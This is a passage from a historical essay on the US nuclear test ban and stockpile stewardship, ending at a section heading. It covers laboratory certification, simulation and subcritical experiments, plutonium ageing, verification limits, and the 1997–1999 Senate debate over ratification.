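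In 1978 the directors had given a negative opinion of a treaty with no end date, which is hard for a careful scientist to endorse. Shalikashvili's version of the question was much easier to answer. The treaty would be permanent, but the laboratories could consent to it a year at a time. A director had only to judge a warhead's current condition and promise to look again in twelve months, rather than predict its condition in 40 years.

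It also gave them a lasting say in whether the ban survived. Under Carter, the directors had needed a helpful energy secretary to reach the president, but their successors would be required to report every year. A report that a critical weapon could no longer be trusted without a test would be the natural first step towards withdrawal under Safeguard F. Reis said this put the laboratories in a "powerful policy position", although formally they only gave advice.

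Reis also stressed the burden on the directors, who had to give their honest view even when it contradicted official policy and would stake their laboratories' scientific reputations on it. Their incentives were mixed. A director who reported that stewardship was failing would cast doubt on a programme that paid for much of his laboratory, while reporting that it was only just working would give him a good argument for a larger budget. The Joint Chiefs gained more clearly, since they no longer had to rely on a single promise made before anyone had tried the new methods.

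Immele, who had asked O'Leary for six tests in 1993, was defending the arrangement in public by 1996. He told a physics meeting that stewardship was "now feasible" without testing or new weapons, though it was difficult and carried some risks (American Physical Society, 1996).

### France tests first

France agreed on 10 August 1995, the day before Clinton's announcement, to accept a complete ban after a last series of tests at Mururoa, in the South Pacific. It had observed a moratorium since 1992, and its decision to resume testing caused an outcry in the region. It carried out six tests in 1995 and 1996 and then moved to a simulation programme of its own.

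According to a report that Florick quotes, the tests were likely to provide data for new submarine and cruise missile warheads, and also for future laser experiments and computer simulations. Clinton had turned down tests for a purpose like the latter in July 1993, though he conceded that they could help the United States prepare for a ban. The French government went ahead and accepted the diplomatic consequences. René Galy-Dejean, who wrote a National Assembly report on simulation, explained that France could not know who the next American president would be and had to consider its own security.

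American weapon scientists therefore got a simulation programme without a final round of tests, while the French got both. The United States could more easily do without the tests, since it could check its calculations against the results of over 1,000 explosions and had, in Florick's judgement, the best computer modelling in the world. China was in a weaker position, and justified its tests by saying that it lacked the computer technology to do the work in a laboratory. Florick worried that American satisfaction with stewardship might leave other countries with weapons they could not keep safe. France and China dealt with this problem by testing until shortly before the ban. China exploded its final device on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September. Clinton and 65 other national leaders signed it that day.

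## How simulation, subcritical experiments and large facilities replaced test explosions

By the time the treaty opened for signature, the American laboratories had gone four years without a nuclear test. A test checked the whole weapon at once by showing whether it gave its expected yield. Gibson (2025), in *Answers from underground*, quotes Joseph Martz, an engineer who started at Los Alamos in the 1980s, as calling testing "the world's biggest shortcut". Designers could see that a weapon worked without understanding every detail of how.

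Stockpile stewardship required weapons scientists to understand much more about how a weapon works than test explosions had. The Department of Energy (2015) describes how its scientists divided a weapon's operation into a sequence of steps, studied each step with models and experiments, and combined them in large simulation codes, which are computer programs that calculate the physics. No permitted experiment covers the whole sequence, so confidence in a weapon depends on many partial results and on the codes that connect them.

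### From a finding to a judgement

The process starts with surveillance, in which technicians withdraw a few weapons from service each year, take them apart and examine the parts. If they find an unexpected change, the laboratories open a "significant finding investigation" to decide whether it matters. If the change is in the primary or secondary, which the laboratories can no longer test in a nuclear explosion, the investigation takes several steps.

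Experimenters first measure the physical effects of the change, for example by firing a projectile at a sample of the aged material and recording how it compresses. Specialists enter the result in a simulation code and calculate how the altered weapon would perform. To check the code, they also simulate devices that the United States exploded before the moratorium and compare the results with measurements from those tests. Designers then judge whether the weapon still has enough performance margin. They may leave the part alone, change the maintenance schedule or replace the part. If only a nuclear test would resolve the question, the laboratory director can say so in the annual assessment.

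Past tests are not a fully independent check on the simulation codes. According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review, the codes contained four adjustable numbers, or "knobs", that stood in for processes scientists did not understand in detail. Users set the knobs so that the code reproduced important features of past tests. The review committee considered the knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. A code adjusted this way should work well for weapons similar to those the laboratories tested, but less well for weapons that differ more from them.

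Weapons in service slowly move away from the tested versions as they age and engineers replace their parts. Garaizar (2010), in *The Need for a Strong Science and Technology Program*, expected this drift to make certification harder. He judged the codes at Livermore and its sister laboratories adequate for most questions about the stockpile, if designers also used old test data and subcritical experiments. Garaizar worked at Livermore and was arguing for more research money, but the National Academies committee raised a similar concern. It knew of no clear way to calculate how close a new problem is to past experience, so experts have to judge. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) recommends keeping the gap between new problems and past experience small by running experiments that combine several effects under near-real conditions, since separate measurements can miss behaviour that appears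 only when the parts interact.

### Margin and uncertainty

According to the National Academies, the laboratories began in 2001 to organise these judgements with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that Los Alamos and Livermore set out to make a common "watch list" of the factors most critical to a weapon's operation. For each factor, they estimate the distance to the point of failure and how far off that estimate might be.

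Primary yield is the standard example. Let V be the best estimate of the lowest yield the primary would produce in service, and T the best estimate of the lowest yield that would set off the secondary. The margin M is V − T. The true yield might be up to U₁ below V, and the true threshold up to U₂ above T, so the total uncertainty U is U₁ + U₂. If M/U is greater than one, the primary will still set off the secondary even if both estimates are as wrong as the designers think possible.

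The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Invented case | V | T | U₁ | U₂ | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weapon | 90 | 60 | 8 | 7 | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| After 25 years | 84 | 60 | 12 | 7 | 24 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Aged, with fresher boost gas | 90 | 60 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Aged, after better measurements | 84 | 60 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 15 | 1.6 |

In this example, ageing lowers the expected yield by six units and makes it harder to predict. The weapon still passes, since its lowest credible yield is 72 and the highest credible threshold is 67, but the ratio has fallen from 2.0 to 1.3. Engineers could partly restore the ratio by replacing the boost gas more often. Scientists could achieve the same improvement without touching the weapon, by measuring the aged material well enough to reduce U₁. This is the practical reason to fund experiments that don't change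 any warhead. But better measurements may also show that V is lower than anyone thought.

The ratio gives a probability of failure only if everyone agrees on what U means. At the time of the National Academies review, the laboratories had no common rule on whether an uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two. The aged weapon has a ratio of 1.3. If its two errors are independent and normally distributed, and U₁ and U₂ are each one standard deviation, the chance that the primary falls below the threshold is about 1 in 24. If U₁ and U₂ are each two standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 3,600. The laboratories generally tried to make U cover every plausible error and wanted ratios well above one, but the National Academies still found that differences in definition caused confusion.

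A single ratio also doesn't show what kind of uncertainty is involved. The committee imagined one stockpile in which loose manufacturing means that only nine in ten weapons work, so using two raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent. In a second stockpile, the weapons are practically identical, and scientists are 90 per cent confident that the physics allows them all to work. Using two of these weapons doesn't raise the chance of success, because either they all work or they all fail. A misunderstood ageing process could affect every weapon of a type, which would put the country in the second position.

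Designers can include in U only the errors they have thought of, and they often estimate those errors with the same codes whose accuracy is in doubt. The makers of the cruise-missile warhead that failed its low-temperature test had believed it was sound, and would presumably have calculated a comfortable ratio before the test. According to the National Academies, one senior Sandia manager told the committee that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal rather than a reality. JASON had reviewed the method a few years earlier and found it promising but unfinished.

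The National Academies committee nevertheless called QMU a sound and valuable aid to experienced designers, who would still have to make the decision. Several designers told the committee that their judgement came from experience, and that fewer people would have it unless the laboratories kept running demanding experiments. In 1987, Livermore had made much the same argument for nuclear tests.

### X-ray images of an implosion

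Experimenters can reproduce the implosion that compresses the pit more closely than any other part of a weapon's operation. At DARHT in Los Alamos, they build a full-scale mock primary with another metal in place of plutonium, detonate its explosives and use two accelerators at right angles to take X-ray images as it collapses. They can then check whether the metal moved as the code predicted. Reis and colleagues say these images allow much more precise analysis of an implosion than was possible in the testing era. But the substitute metal only approximates plutonium, and the experiment involves no nuclear reaction.

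Subcritical experiments in Nevada use real plutonium, in amounts and arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Chris Frankle, a Los Alamos physicist whom Gibson interviewed, calls them "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium". The experiments show how the plutonium moves, how its density changes and how evenly it implodes. They cannot show boosting or anything that happens in the secondary, since both depend on a chain reaction.

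Crews conduct the experiments about 1,000 feet underground, in tunnels extended from shafts drilled in 1968 for a nuclear test that never took place. Each early experiment needed its own alcove, which crews then filled with grout. In 2003 the site added Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines that still provides the main images. Implosions beside Cygnus now happen inside steel vessels, so crews can reuse the room. After each shot, they seal the vessel permanently at the end of a tunnel. In 2024 the Energy Department renamed the U1a complex the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation, or PULSE.

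Subcritical experiments have become less frequent. The first 27 took place between July 1997 and December 2012, ending with Pollux. Only seven more followed over the next eleven years, the last of them on 14 May 2024. Counting experiments understates progress, because instruments have improved. An official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said that a new diagnostic tool had collected more data from Pollux than all the earlier subcritical experiments had produced together.

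The 2024 experiment was the first in a series called Nimble, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme within the Energy Department (NNSA, 2024). ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore fires underground subcritical experiment at Nevada site* reports that a Livermore official had expected the first of the three Nimble shots by the end of September 2023, so it came more than seven months late.

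NNSA wants to carry out these experiments more often. Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to begin another series in early 2026, which its test director had been preparing for since 2018. On 3 February 2026 the laboratory qualified a six-foot steel vessel for a subcritical experiment, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (DNFSB, 2026). The board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, had questioned whether such vessels would hold in the worst case, because they meet only part of the engineering code for pressure vessels. The Energy Department replied that their unusual use justified a tailored standard. The Nevada site also plans a new hoist to support more frequent experiments (DNFSB, 2026).

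Two new machines are meant to fill gaps that Cygnus leaves. ZEUS will send a burst of neutrons through imploding plutonium and record the gamma rays from the fissions they cause, which will show how close the metal comes to a self-sustaining reaction. The DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) gives spring 2028 as the planned start for ZEUS. Scorpius, an accelerator about 400 feet long, will take a series of four images near the end of an implosion and should be ready in the early 2030s. The weapons programme identified the need for data on this late stage back in 2014, so even if the schedule holds, designers will have waited more than fifteen years for the full set of measurements.

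### Fusion in the laboratory

Boosting and the operation of the secondary involve temperatures and pressures that chemical explosives cannot produce, so the laboratories use lasers and electrical pulses to study matter under such conditions. Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, filling it with X-rays that compress a capsule about two millimetres across. The capsule contains hydrogen fuel at roughly −254 °C. If the capsule collapses evenly enough, the fuel ignites, meaning that heat from the first fusion reactions drives further reactions. Omega, at the University of Rochester, is a smaller laser for related experiments. Sandia's Z machine discharges a very large electric current through a target, producing intense X-rays and magnetic pressure.

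Scientists use all three to measure basic properties of hot material, such as how strongly it absorbs X-rays and how its pressure depends on its density and temperature. They put these measurements into the weapon codes. None of the machines reproduces a boosted primary or a secondary at full size, so designers rely on the codes to extrapolate from a tiny target to a warhead.

NIF also provided an unplanned test of that kind of prediction. According to Reis and colleagues, the best codes available when Livermore designed it suggested that ignition was feasible at a scale the laboratory could reach, but the laser had not achieved it when they wrote in 2016. By then, better instruments and three-dimensional simulations had shown that small flaws and uneven laser light distorted the capsules far more than designers had expected. Even a supporting membrane 110 nanometres thick could noticeably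 disturb an implosion.

NIF finally achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. In April 2025 Livermore produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a record at the time. The long delay is a reason for caution about using codes outside the range of past experiments. It does not show that the codes are equally unreliable for existing warheads, because designers could check those calculations against more than 1,000 nuclear tests but had no earlier laboratory ignition to guide them at NIF. The delay also shows the value of experiments, since researchers learned that their predictions were wrong only by trying to achieve ignition.

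The facilities have also taken over some of the work on weapon effects once done in underground tests. A later NIF experiment yielded 3.6 megajoules from 2.065 megajoules of laser energy and recreated some of the conditions a US warhead might meet from enemy missile defences, according to AFCEA. Sandia's HERMES III accelerator produces bursts of X-rays and gamma rays for similar work. These sources irradiate parts and materials, while an underground test could expose a much larger system to several effects at once.

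### How plutonium ages

When stewardship began, plutonium metal had existed for only about 50 years, and nobody knew how it would behave after 80 or 100. Its main isotope, plutonium-239, decays very slowly, and each decay knocks atoms in the metal out of place and leaves a helium atom. Many experts feared that the helium would gather into growing cavities, making the metal swell and weaken fairly suddenly.

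Los Alamos and Livermore examined plutonium from old weapons and made samples that aged faster by adding plutonium-238, which decays more than 250 times as quickly as plutonium-239. They found helium bubbles but no sudden swelling, and other properties changed smoothly. In October 2006 the laboratories reported that most pits in most weapon types had estimated lifetimes of at least 85 years. JASON reviewed the work and put the minimum lifetime for most types at more than 100 years.

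These estimates came with the caveat that scientists lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives compress it as they would in a weapon. Reis and colleagues repeated this caveat a decade later. Some small experiments help to fill the gap. In one programme, a gas gun fires a projectile at a roughly dime-sized plutonium target. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *JASPER Collaboration Hits Nuclear Bullseye* reports that the laboratory began making such targets in 2024 so that the experiments could run more often.

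The evidence on plutonium ageing has since become slightly less reassuring. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that tests before 2010 found no degradation that mattered to weapon performance, partly because the metal repairs some of its own radiation damage. After 2010 researchers began to see some ageing effects, and in 2021 NNSA started a ten-year research plan. Halfway through the plan, JASON concluded that the plutonium was ageing slowly and that the changes did not cast doubt on current weapon performance. It expects the laboratories to deliver updated assessments for each weapon system by fiscal year 2030.

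JASON defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, so weapon types with larger margins can tolerate more change in their plutonium. The group also warned against relying on statistical analysis of old data collected for other purposes. Because the new machines in Nevada were late, it urged NNSA to run experiments on them before 2030 if possible and no later than fiscal 2035. It also wanted the country to be able to make new pits in case the later results were worse.

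### The computing initiative

In 1993 Reis's planners estimated that the laboratories needed computers 10,000 times as fast as the best available, and a million times as fast as those the laboratories routinely used for weapon calculations. The planners allowed ten years, partly because the last designers with testing experience would soon retire. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every 18 months, speed would have increased only about 100 times in that period, so reaching 10,000 required doubling it every nine months.

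The Energy Department worked with computer manufacturers to develop machines that divided a calculation among thousands of processors. It had the laboratories take turns buying each new, larger machine. The goal was 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Reis and colleagues report that the programme met its milestones. Livermore's Sequoia ran at about 17 petaflops in 2016, or 170 times the goal. In November 2024 its successor, El Capitan, reached 1.7 exaflops, about 17,000 times the goal.

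This was the most clearly successful of the substitutes by its own measure, but designers needed more than speed. In 2009, after the laboratories had passed the original target, Garaizar reported that two-dimensional simulations were routine but full three-dimensional ones still took days or weeks on the fastest machines. Estimating uncertainty requires hundreds or thousands of runs, and a thousand one-week simulations, run one after another, would take 19 years.

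Faster computers have eased that constraint, but they cannot make up for a process left out of the equations or for missing measurements of a material. The National Academies committee listed both among the main limits on the codes, and stressed that only comparison with experiments can show how far a model departs from nature. Simulation replaced test explosions only in combination with data from old tests and new experiments.

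### Where the ban's line runs

The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The American reading, zero yield, depends on whether a fission chain reaction can sustain itself. This is determined by k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, one fission leads on average to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the reaction dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − k), or ten, fissions. If k is greater than one, the reaction grows until the material flies apart.

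A subcritical experiment keeps k below one throughout. Some fission still happens, because plutonium atoms occasionally split on their own, and experimenters will use ZEUS to cause more. A zero-yield experiment therefore still releases some nuclear energy. A hydronuclear test raises k above one for an instant, so the United States regards it as banned however little energy it releases.

The line at k = 1 marks a real change in the physics, though the distinction can seem fine when the amounts of energy are so small. A yield limit of four pounds or 500 tons would instead be a number that governments had bargained over, and a country allowed a small growing reaction could exceed it by accident. For each American experiment, scientists prepare an evaluation to show that the device will remain subcritical during operations under normal and abnormal conditions, according to the DNFSB's *NNSS Report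 for February 2026* (2026).

Laser fusion needed a different justification, because ignition produces a self-sustaining fusion reaction. At a 1975 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States said that fusion in millimetre-sized pellets, started by lasers or particle beams and safely contained in a vessel, did not involve a nuclear explosive device. The Clinton administration applied the same reasoning to the test ban. Its 1997 analysis of the treaty for the Senate listed laser fusion, pulsed-power experiments and subcritical experiments among the activities the treaty would permit.

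Some critics replied that ignition was itself a small nuclear explosion and that the treaty made no exception for it. The energy figures partly support them. NIF's 8.6 megajoules equal about four and a half pounds of TNT, slightly more than the four-pound limit for hydronuclear tests that Clinton rejected in 1995. The better defence of the exemption is practical, since a capsule that ignites only inside a stadium-sized laser is not a weapon and cannot directly test one. But this means that the line between permitted and banned work depends on both physics and what governments agreed to call an explosion.

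### What outsiders can check

Other governments cannot easily tell whether a country observes the American zero-yield standard. A subcritical experiment and a hydronuclear test can use similar explosives in the same kind of tunnel. The chemical explosive supplies most of the energy in both, so the ground shakes in much the same way, and better seismometers would not solve this problem. A sealed vessel also keeps radioactive material from escaping. NNSA has said that all 34 of its subcritical experiments up to May 2024 complied with zero yield, but foreign governments cannot independently verify this.

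Larger secret tests are also hard to detect if a country "decouples" them, usually by exploding the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. In 2026 the United States accused China of doing this in June 2020. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume testing, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*. On 30 September 2026 NNSA detonated chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA 2026). The experiment should help detect decoupled tests, but not nuclear reactions so weak that the device's own chemical explosive hides them.

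The main proposal for the smallest experiments has been to let foreigners watch. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, offered to work with other countries on a system that would let each bring radiation detectors to the others' subcritical experiments. Neutrons and gamma rays could reveal a growing chain reaction that seismometers would miss. The hosts would have to prevent the same measurements from revealing secret details of the device, and visitors would learn only about the experiments they were invited to. That November NNSA took a more modest step and showed non-governmental experts the Cygnus machine and the room where the implosions take place (Kimball 2024, *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*). Such a visit can make the official account more believable, but it cannot show what happens during an experiment.

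Domestic oversight has recently become less open. After a memorandum from Energy Department leaders in March 2026, the department's Nevada office began denying the safety board some of the information it requested. In July the board suspended publication of many of its routine reports on the department's nuclear sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). The reports covered safety, not treaty compliance, but they were among the few regular public accounts of preparations for subcritical experiments.

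## Objections from both sides and the Senate's rejection (1997–1999)

Most of these machines were still being planned or built when President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 September 1997. Ratification required a two-thirds vote, and over the next two years stockpile stewardship drew criticism from both advocates of disarmament, who said the laboratories were getting far more than the weapons required, and advocates of testing, who said nobody yet knew whether it would work as a substitute for testing.

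### The payoff charge

Greg Mello, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida, three critics of the weapons laboratories, made the disarmament case most fully in *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). They called the programme a "political payoff" to laboratories that had resisted a complete ban for decades. The Natural Resources Defense Council had already described it in similar terms, according to *Without Explosions to Test the Aging Nuclear Arsenal* (Physics Today, March 1997). The same article quotes Frank von Hippel, who had seen the bargain take shape from inside the White House, as saying that stewardship was less about preserving the stockpile than about "preserving the weapons-designer community".

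Critics argued that the laboratories could block the treaty and that the existing weapons needed only regular inspection and new copies of any parts that wore out. The government nevertheless promised $4.5 billion a year for ten years, much of it for new physics research and computing. If the weapons did not need that research, the critics reasoned, its purpose must have been to buy the laboratories' consent. Mello and colleagues thought the Energy Department could cut $2.6 billion from its $4.53 billion request for fiscal 2000 and still maintain a very large arsenal.

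The laboratories had bargaining power. Their directors had helped turn Carter against a ban, and Mello and colleagues argued that Clinton had even more to lose from their opposition. In 1995 the nuclear powers had promised a test ban to win the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a failure would put that treaty at risk too. The directors could make it very hard for senators to vote for a permanent ban, but they could not make a president test, and Clinton had extended the moratorium in 1993 against the laboratories' wishes.

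Some supporters of the treaty evidently believed this, because they kept quiet about projects they thought wasteful. Von Hippel sat on an Energy Department panel that reviewed the security implications of NIF, the Livermore laser. He told AIP that some members had concerns but took no strong stand for fear of damaging the chances of a zero-yield ban. A Democratic Senate aide told a member of Mello's group that NIF and the Nevada site deserved no money, but that the senator was "not going to get in the way of the CTBT". The aide is anonymous, and opponents of the programme chose the quotation, but together with von Hippel's account it suggests that stewardship escaped some scrutiny because the treaty depended on it.

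The price also rose as the treaty reached the Senate. The administration had asked for about $4 billion for fiscal 1998, and Congress had provided $4.2 billion. When officials submitted the treaty, they promised about $4.5 billion a year. At a hearing printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), Senator Thad Cochran asked Reis what the extra $500 million would buy. Reis could not point to any single item, and said that the planners now understood the requirements better. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, home of the test site, called this explanation "reasonable and believable" in a statement for another hearing two days later, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998). The new figure was within the range of $4–5 billion a year that Reis's planners had estimated in 1993.

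Reis also said about half the money would go to production, much of it at factories outside the laboratories. Mello and colleagues saw including the factories as a way to widen support in Congress, and quoted an insider who said the laboratories alone "could not pull the train".

None of this proves that the stewardship program was unnecessary, since a government can pay for useful work and win an ally with the same money. The charge therefore depends on whether inspection and replacement would have been enough to maintain the stockpile.

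### Inspection and replacement alone

Mello and colleagues called their alternative "curatorship". Technicians would keep inspecting the weapons, and factories would replace faulty parts using the original designs and, where possible, the original processes. A relatively small scientific staff would look after the designs. The critics pointed out that secondaries had shown almost no reliability problems and that, according to studies, plutonium pits would last at least half a century. According to the Energy Department, existing inspections would reveal a problem at least five years before a weapon failed. The critics argued that replacing a cracked part would give at least as much confidence as studying it on a computer.

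Russia already worked roughly this way, rebuilding its weapons continually. When Senator Carl Levin asked why the United States did not do the same, Reis answered that Russia probably employed 100,000 people in weapons production, compared with about 30,000 in the United States, and that every rebuild could introduce defects. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, explained in a letter to Senator Jon Kyl that some materials were no longer available and that factories could no longer repeat some processes. The laboratories therefore had to understand how slightly different parts would behave.

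Robert Barker, a former Livermore weapon designer who wanted testing to continue, thought Russia might be better placed to rebuild its weapons. Its engineers had apparently planned for rebuilding from the start and been able to test the copies. American engineers had expected to replace each design with a newer one, and might not have specified every detail that mattered.

This is a strong reply to curatorship, and the unexplained loss of yield in the rebuilt Poseidon warhead supports it. The critics also used JASON's work selectively. They cited its finding that American primaries were reliable and would remain so with existing inspections and, if necessary, spare pits. But according to AIP, a JASON panel also reported that rebuilding old weapons, though necessary, would not be enough. The panel wanted a "focused, multifaceted program" to understand how the weapons aged.

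Mello and colleagues asked why the country needed a substitute for reliability tests when the laboratories had considered such tests unnecessary. James Schlesinger, Carter's energy secretary, gave an answer at the October hearing, although he was there to criticise the treaty. Designers had expected a warhead to last about 20 years, and the armed forces had usually replaced it with a newly tested design before it deteriorated. Those replacements stopped when testing did, so the weapons would now grow older than any the country had relied on before. Reis expected most of the designers with test experience to retire within about ten years, just as the weapons reached the end of their design lives.

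Later evidence supports the critics on one point, since the laboratories' 2006 estimates of pit life were well above the half century that Mello and colleagues had claimed. But those estimates came from research on aged plutonium, which went further than inspecting weapons and replacing parts.

### Paying for skills

NIF is harder to defend as a way of maintaining existing warheads. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, told Kyl that about 85 per cent of its early experiments would concern weapon physics. Half of those, or only about 43 per cent of all the early experiments, would address weapon questions directly, and the other half would try to achieve ignition. Tarter valued the ignition attempts as a severe test of whether his scientists could predict a complicated experiment, and he thought success would give outsiders more faith in their judgement.

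Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on nuclear weapons, said in an article quoted by Mello and colleagues that only part of NIF's work concerned stewardship. He thought much of that part had more to do with keeping up expertise in case the treaty collapsed than with maintaining the nine existing designs. Ray Kidder, by then retired from Livermore, expected NIF's laser to help indirectly, by giving scientists challenging research in similar physics.

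Tarter and the critics therefore agreed that much of the laser's value lay in training and keeping skilled people, but disagreed about how many the country still needed. Even Mello and colleagues, who considered mock implosions unnecessary for certifying existing weapons, left money for some in their alternative budget purely to maintain skills at Los Alamos.

Hecker credited the programme with raising morale. In 1995, he wrote, his staff were discouraged, and some of the best had left weapons work or were preparing to leave. Two years later the best people were joining. Reis told senators that he had as much confidence in the weapons as in 1993, or perhaps more, citing the changed mood at the laboratories. A sceptic could attribute the same changes to a successful payoff.

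The laboratory directors went on vouching for the stockpile throughout the long wait for ignition at NIF, so ignition was evidently not essential for that purpose, at least in those years. The critics were probably right that part of the spending on large facilities had more to do with the laboratories' future than with the condition of the warheads, but they were wrong to dismiss most of the new science for that reason.

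### Whether the programme kept weapon design alive

The same critics said stewardship would keep weapon design going and so defeat one of the main purposes of a test ban. Mello and colleagues quote good evidence for this from the Energy Department, which described the work it was funding as including "initial design and development of all new weapon designs". Reis told senators that part of the task was to preserve the ability to produce new weapons if a president and Congress asked for them. Von Hippel expected the laboratories to be able to design workable variations on existing weapons, and said the administration had not decided whether to let them.

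Tarter thought it unlikely that anyone could certify an entirely new warhead without tests, at least by the standards of the time. Some modifications to tested designs might be possible, depending on how cautious the design was and how far it departed from what the laboratories had already tested. Reid similarly said that the treaty "only inhibits" the development of new weapons, and that it would be "foolhardy in the extreme" for the United States to deploy a new design without a test. But he noted that the country had used one of its earliest designs without testing it, so a government content with a simple weapon might take the risk.

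The laboratories had already adapted the B61 bomb to replace the much older B53, producing a version that could penetrate the ground before exploding. Reis stressed that they had changed only the conditions the bomb had to withstand, not its nuclear components. The modification was consistent with the ban and with Tarter's distinction. It also showed that a country could give its arsenal new military uses without changing a nuclear design.

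Mello and colleagues also warned that untested innovations would reduce confidence in the stockpile and so strengthen the case for resuming tests. This could happen only if the directors approved the kind of designs that Tarter said he would probably refuse. Barker, on the other side of the argument, complained that the ban would stop the country from modernising its weapons to meet new threats and from adding the latest safety features to all of them. His complaint is some evidence that the restraint was real, even though the critics considered it too weak.

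The dispute also affected how other countries viewed the treaty. India, which had refused to sign it in 1996, carried out nuclear tests in May 1998 and, according to Mello and colleagues, cited the American programme as one justification. Stewardship was probably not a major cause. India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, and Schlesinger had told senators seven months before the 1998 tests that Indian and Pakistani decisions depended on regional circumstances and that American testing scarcely affected them. But the programme made it easier for India to argue that the treaty was unequal.

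India was not alone in its suspicions. Schlesinger reported a belief abroad that the treaty was "the Americans pulling a fast one", since other countries could not match their technology. France and Russia in particular were pressing the United States to share its computing power and results. Reis lent support to this belief when he told Levin that the United States would probably be better able than other nuclear powers to maintain its weapons without tests. Improvements in the American substitute for testing therefore gave other governments more reason to think that the ban favoured the United States.

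### The unproven substitute

Schlesinger objected that nobody could yet say whether stewardship would work. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline over the decades. Stewardship might slow the decline, but the main facilities would take about ten years to complete, and scientists would then need more years to assess the results. He described "an extended unlearning curve" in which, after 36 years without tests, the country would depend on people who had never designed or tested a nuclear weapon.

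He also objected that officials had asked the laboratories only how best to preserve confidence under a ban. If testing were allowed, he said, the best way to preserve it would still include occasional tests of one or two kilotons.

Schlesinger supported stewardship and would have wanted it even if testing continued. He said he was not worried about the next decade, but he objected to a permanent ban that allowed no yield. He would have been more comfortable with a time limit and occasional small tests. The JASON review of 1995 had already answered part of this objection.

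Reis pointed in reply to the annual assessment, which meant the government would not have to wait a decade to learn whether the programme was working. If the directors said one year that they needed a test, that might even count as a success, because the programme would have identified the problem. Asked whether stewardship could maintain the weapons for 10, 20 or 30 years, he gave "an almost—almost—unqualified yes". He told Levin that his main reservation was whether future Congresses would pay for it.

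Barker doubted that the people certifying the stockpile each year could always recognise trouble. "An annual certification is good the day it is made," he told the senators. He had been the Pentagon's chief adviser on nuclear weapons for more than five years, and about once a year the Energy Department had told him that an entire class of weapons was unsafe or might not work. The day before each warning, he said, he could have obtained endless assurances that all was well.

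Barker thought the laboratories should have checked their new methods against nuclear tests before giving up testing. In the late 1980s Congress had asked for a programme to do this, and the plan called for about ten tests a year for ten years. The 1992 moratorium ended it. The programme would have been the most direct way to find out whether the substitutes worked, but it would also have required around a hundred more explosions. Clinton had judged in 1993 that even 15 more tests would do too much diplomatic harm.

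Some people inside the weapons programme shared these doubts. Cochran, who chaired the hearing, said his staff had met senior officials from the laboratories and the Energy Department and found a "nearly universal" preference for waiting until stewardship was more mature. "We do not know if stockpile stewardship is good enough," one told them. Cochran did not name the speakers, and he was choosing remarks to support his own concerns. But they are consistent with Reis's later recollection that the laboratories had accepted the job before they were sure they could do it.

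### What the directors told the Senate

In 1997 Kyl, an Arizona Republican, sent Hecker and Tarter the same 21 questions. He first asked whether confidence in the weapons would decline without testing. Hecker answered that it had already "decreased somewhat" in five years, though he considered the decline manageable and had certified his laboratory's weapons again that month. He added that the laboratories "could not guarantee" the weapons indefinitely without tests. Tarter said he remained confident, but that confidence would fall to an unacceptable level without either a successful stewardship programme or extensive testing.

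Kyl also asked why Livermore had abandoned its long-held view that testing was essential. Tarter replied that the view "has not changed in a fundamental way". He said new warheads still needed tests, but the laboratory's mission was now to look after old ones. He also cited better technology and a decade of progress in weapon science.

The laboratory's mission had changed, but Tarter understated how far its position had moved. In its 1987 report, the laboratory had concluded that even existing weapons could not be maintained for long without tests, and that an identical copy of an old warhead should be tested. Barker put that report into the hearing record, where senators could compare it with Tarter's letter.

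Both directors said that some testing would help. Tarter said a reliability test would need a yield of at least about 500 tons to be useful, while Hecker thought that one or two tests a year, ideally of around ten kilotons, would be useful for checking the new tools. Neither wanted occasional tests in place of stewardship. Hecker argued that such a programme would leave the laboratories dependent on a small amount of test data and without the understanding to solve new problems. He therefore preferred a ban with well-funded stewardship to a cheap programme with a few tests. This preference suited his laboratory's interests, but it was also technically reasonable.

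The three laboratory directors told the Senate Armed Services Committee much the same thing in October 1999. They could offer no permanent guarantee without tests, but were confident that a fully funded and sustained programme could maintain the deterrent. A senator could cite the lack of a guarantee to justify voting against the treaty, or the directors' confidence to justify voting for it.

### The vote of October 1999

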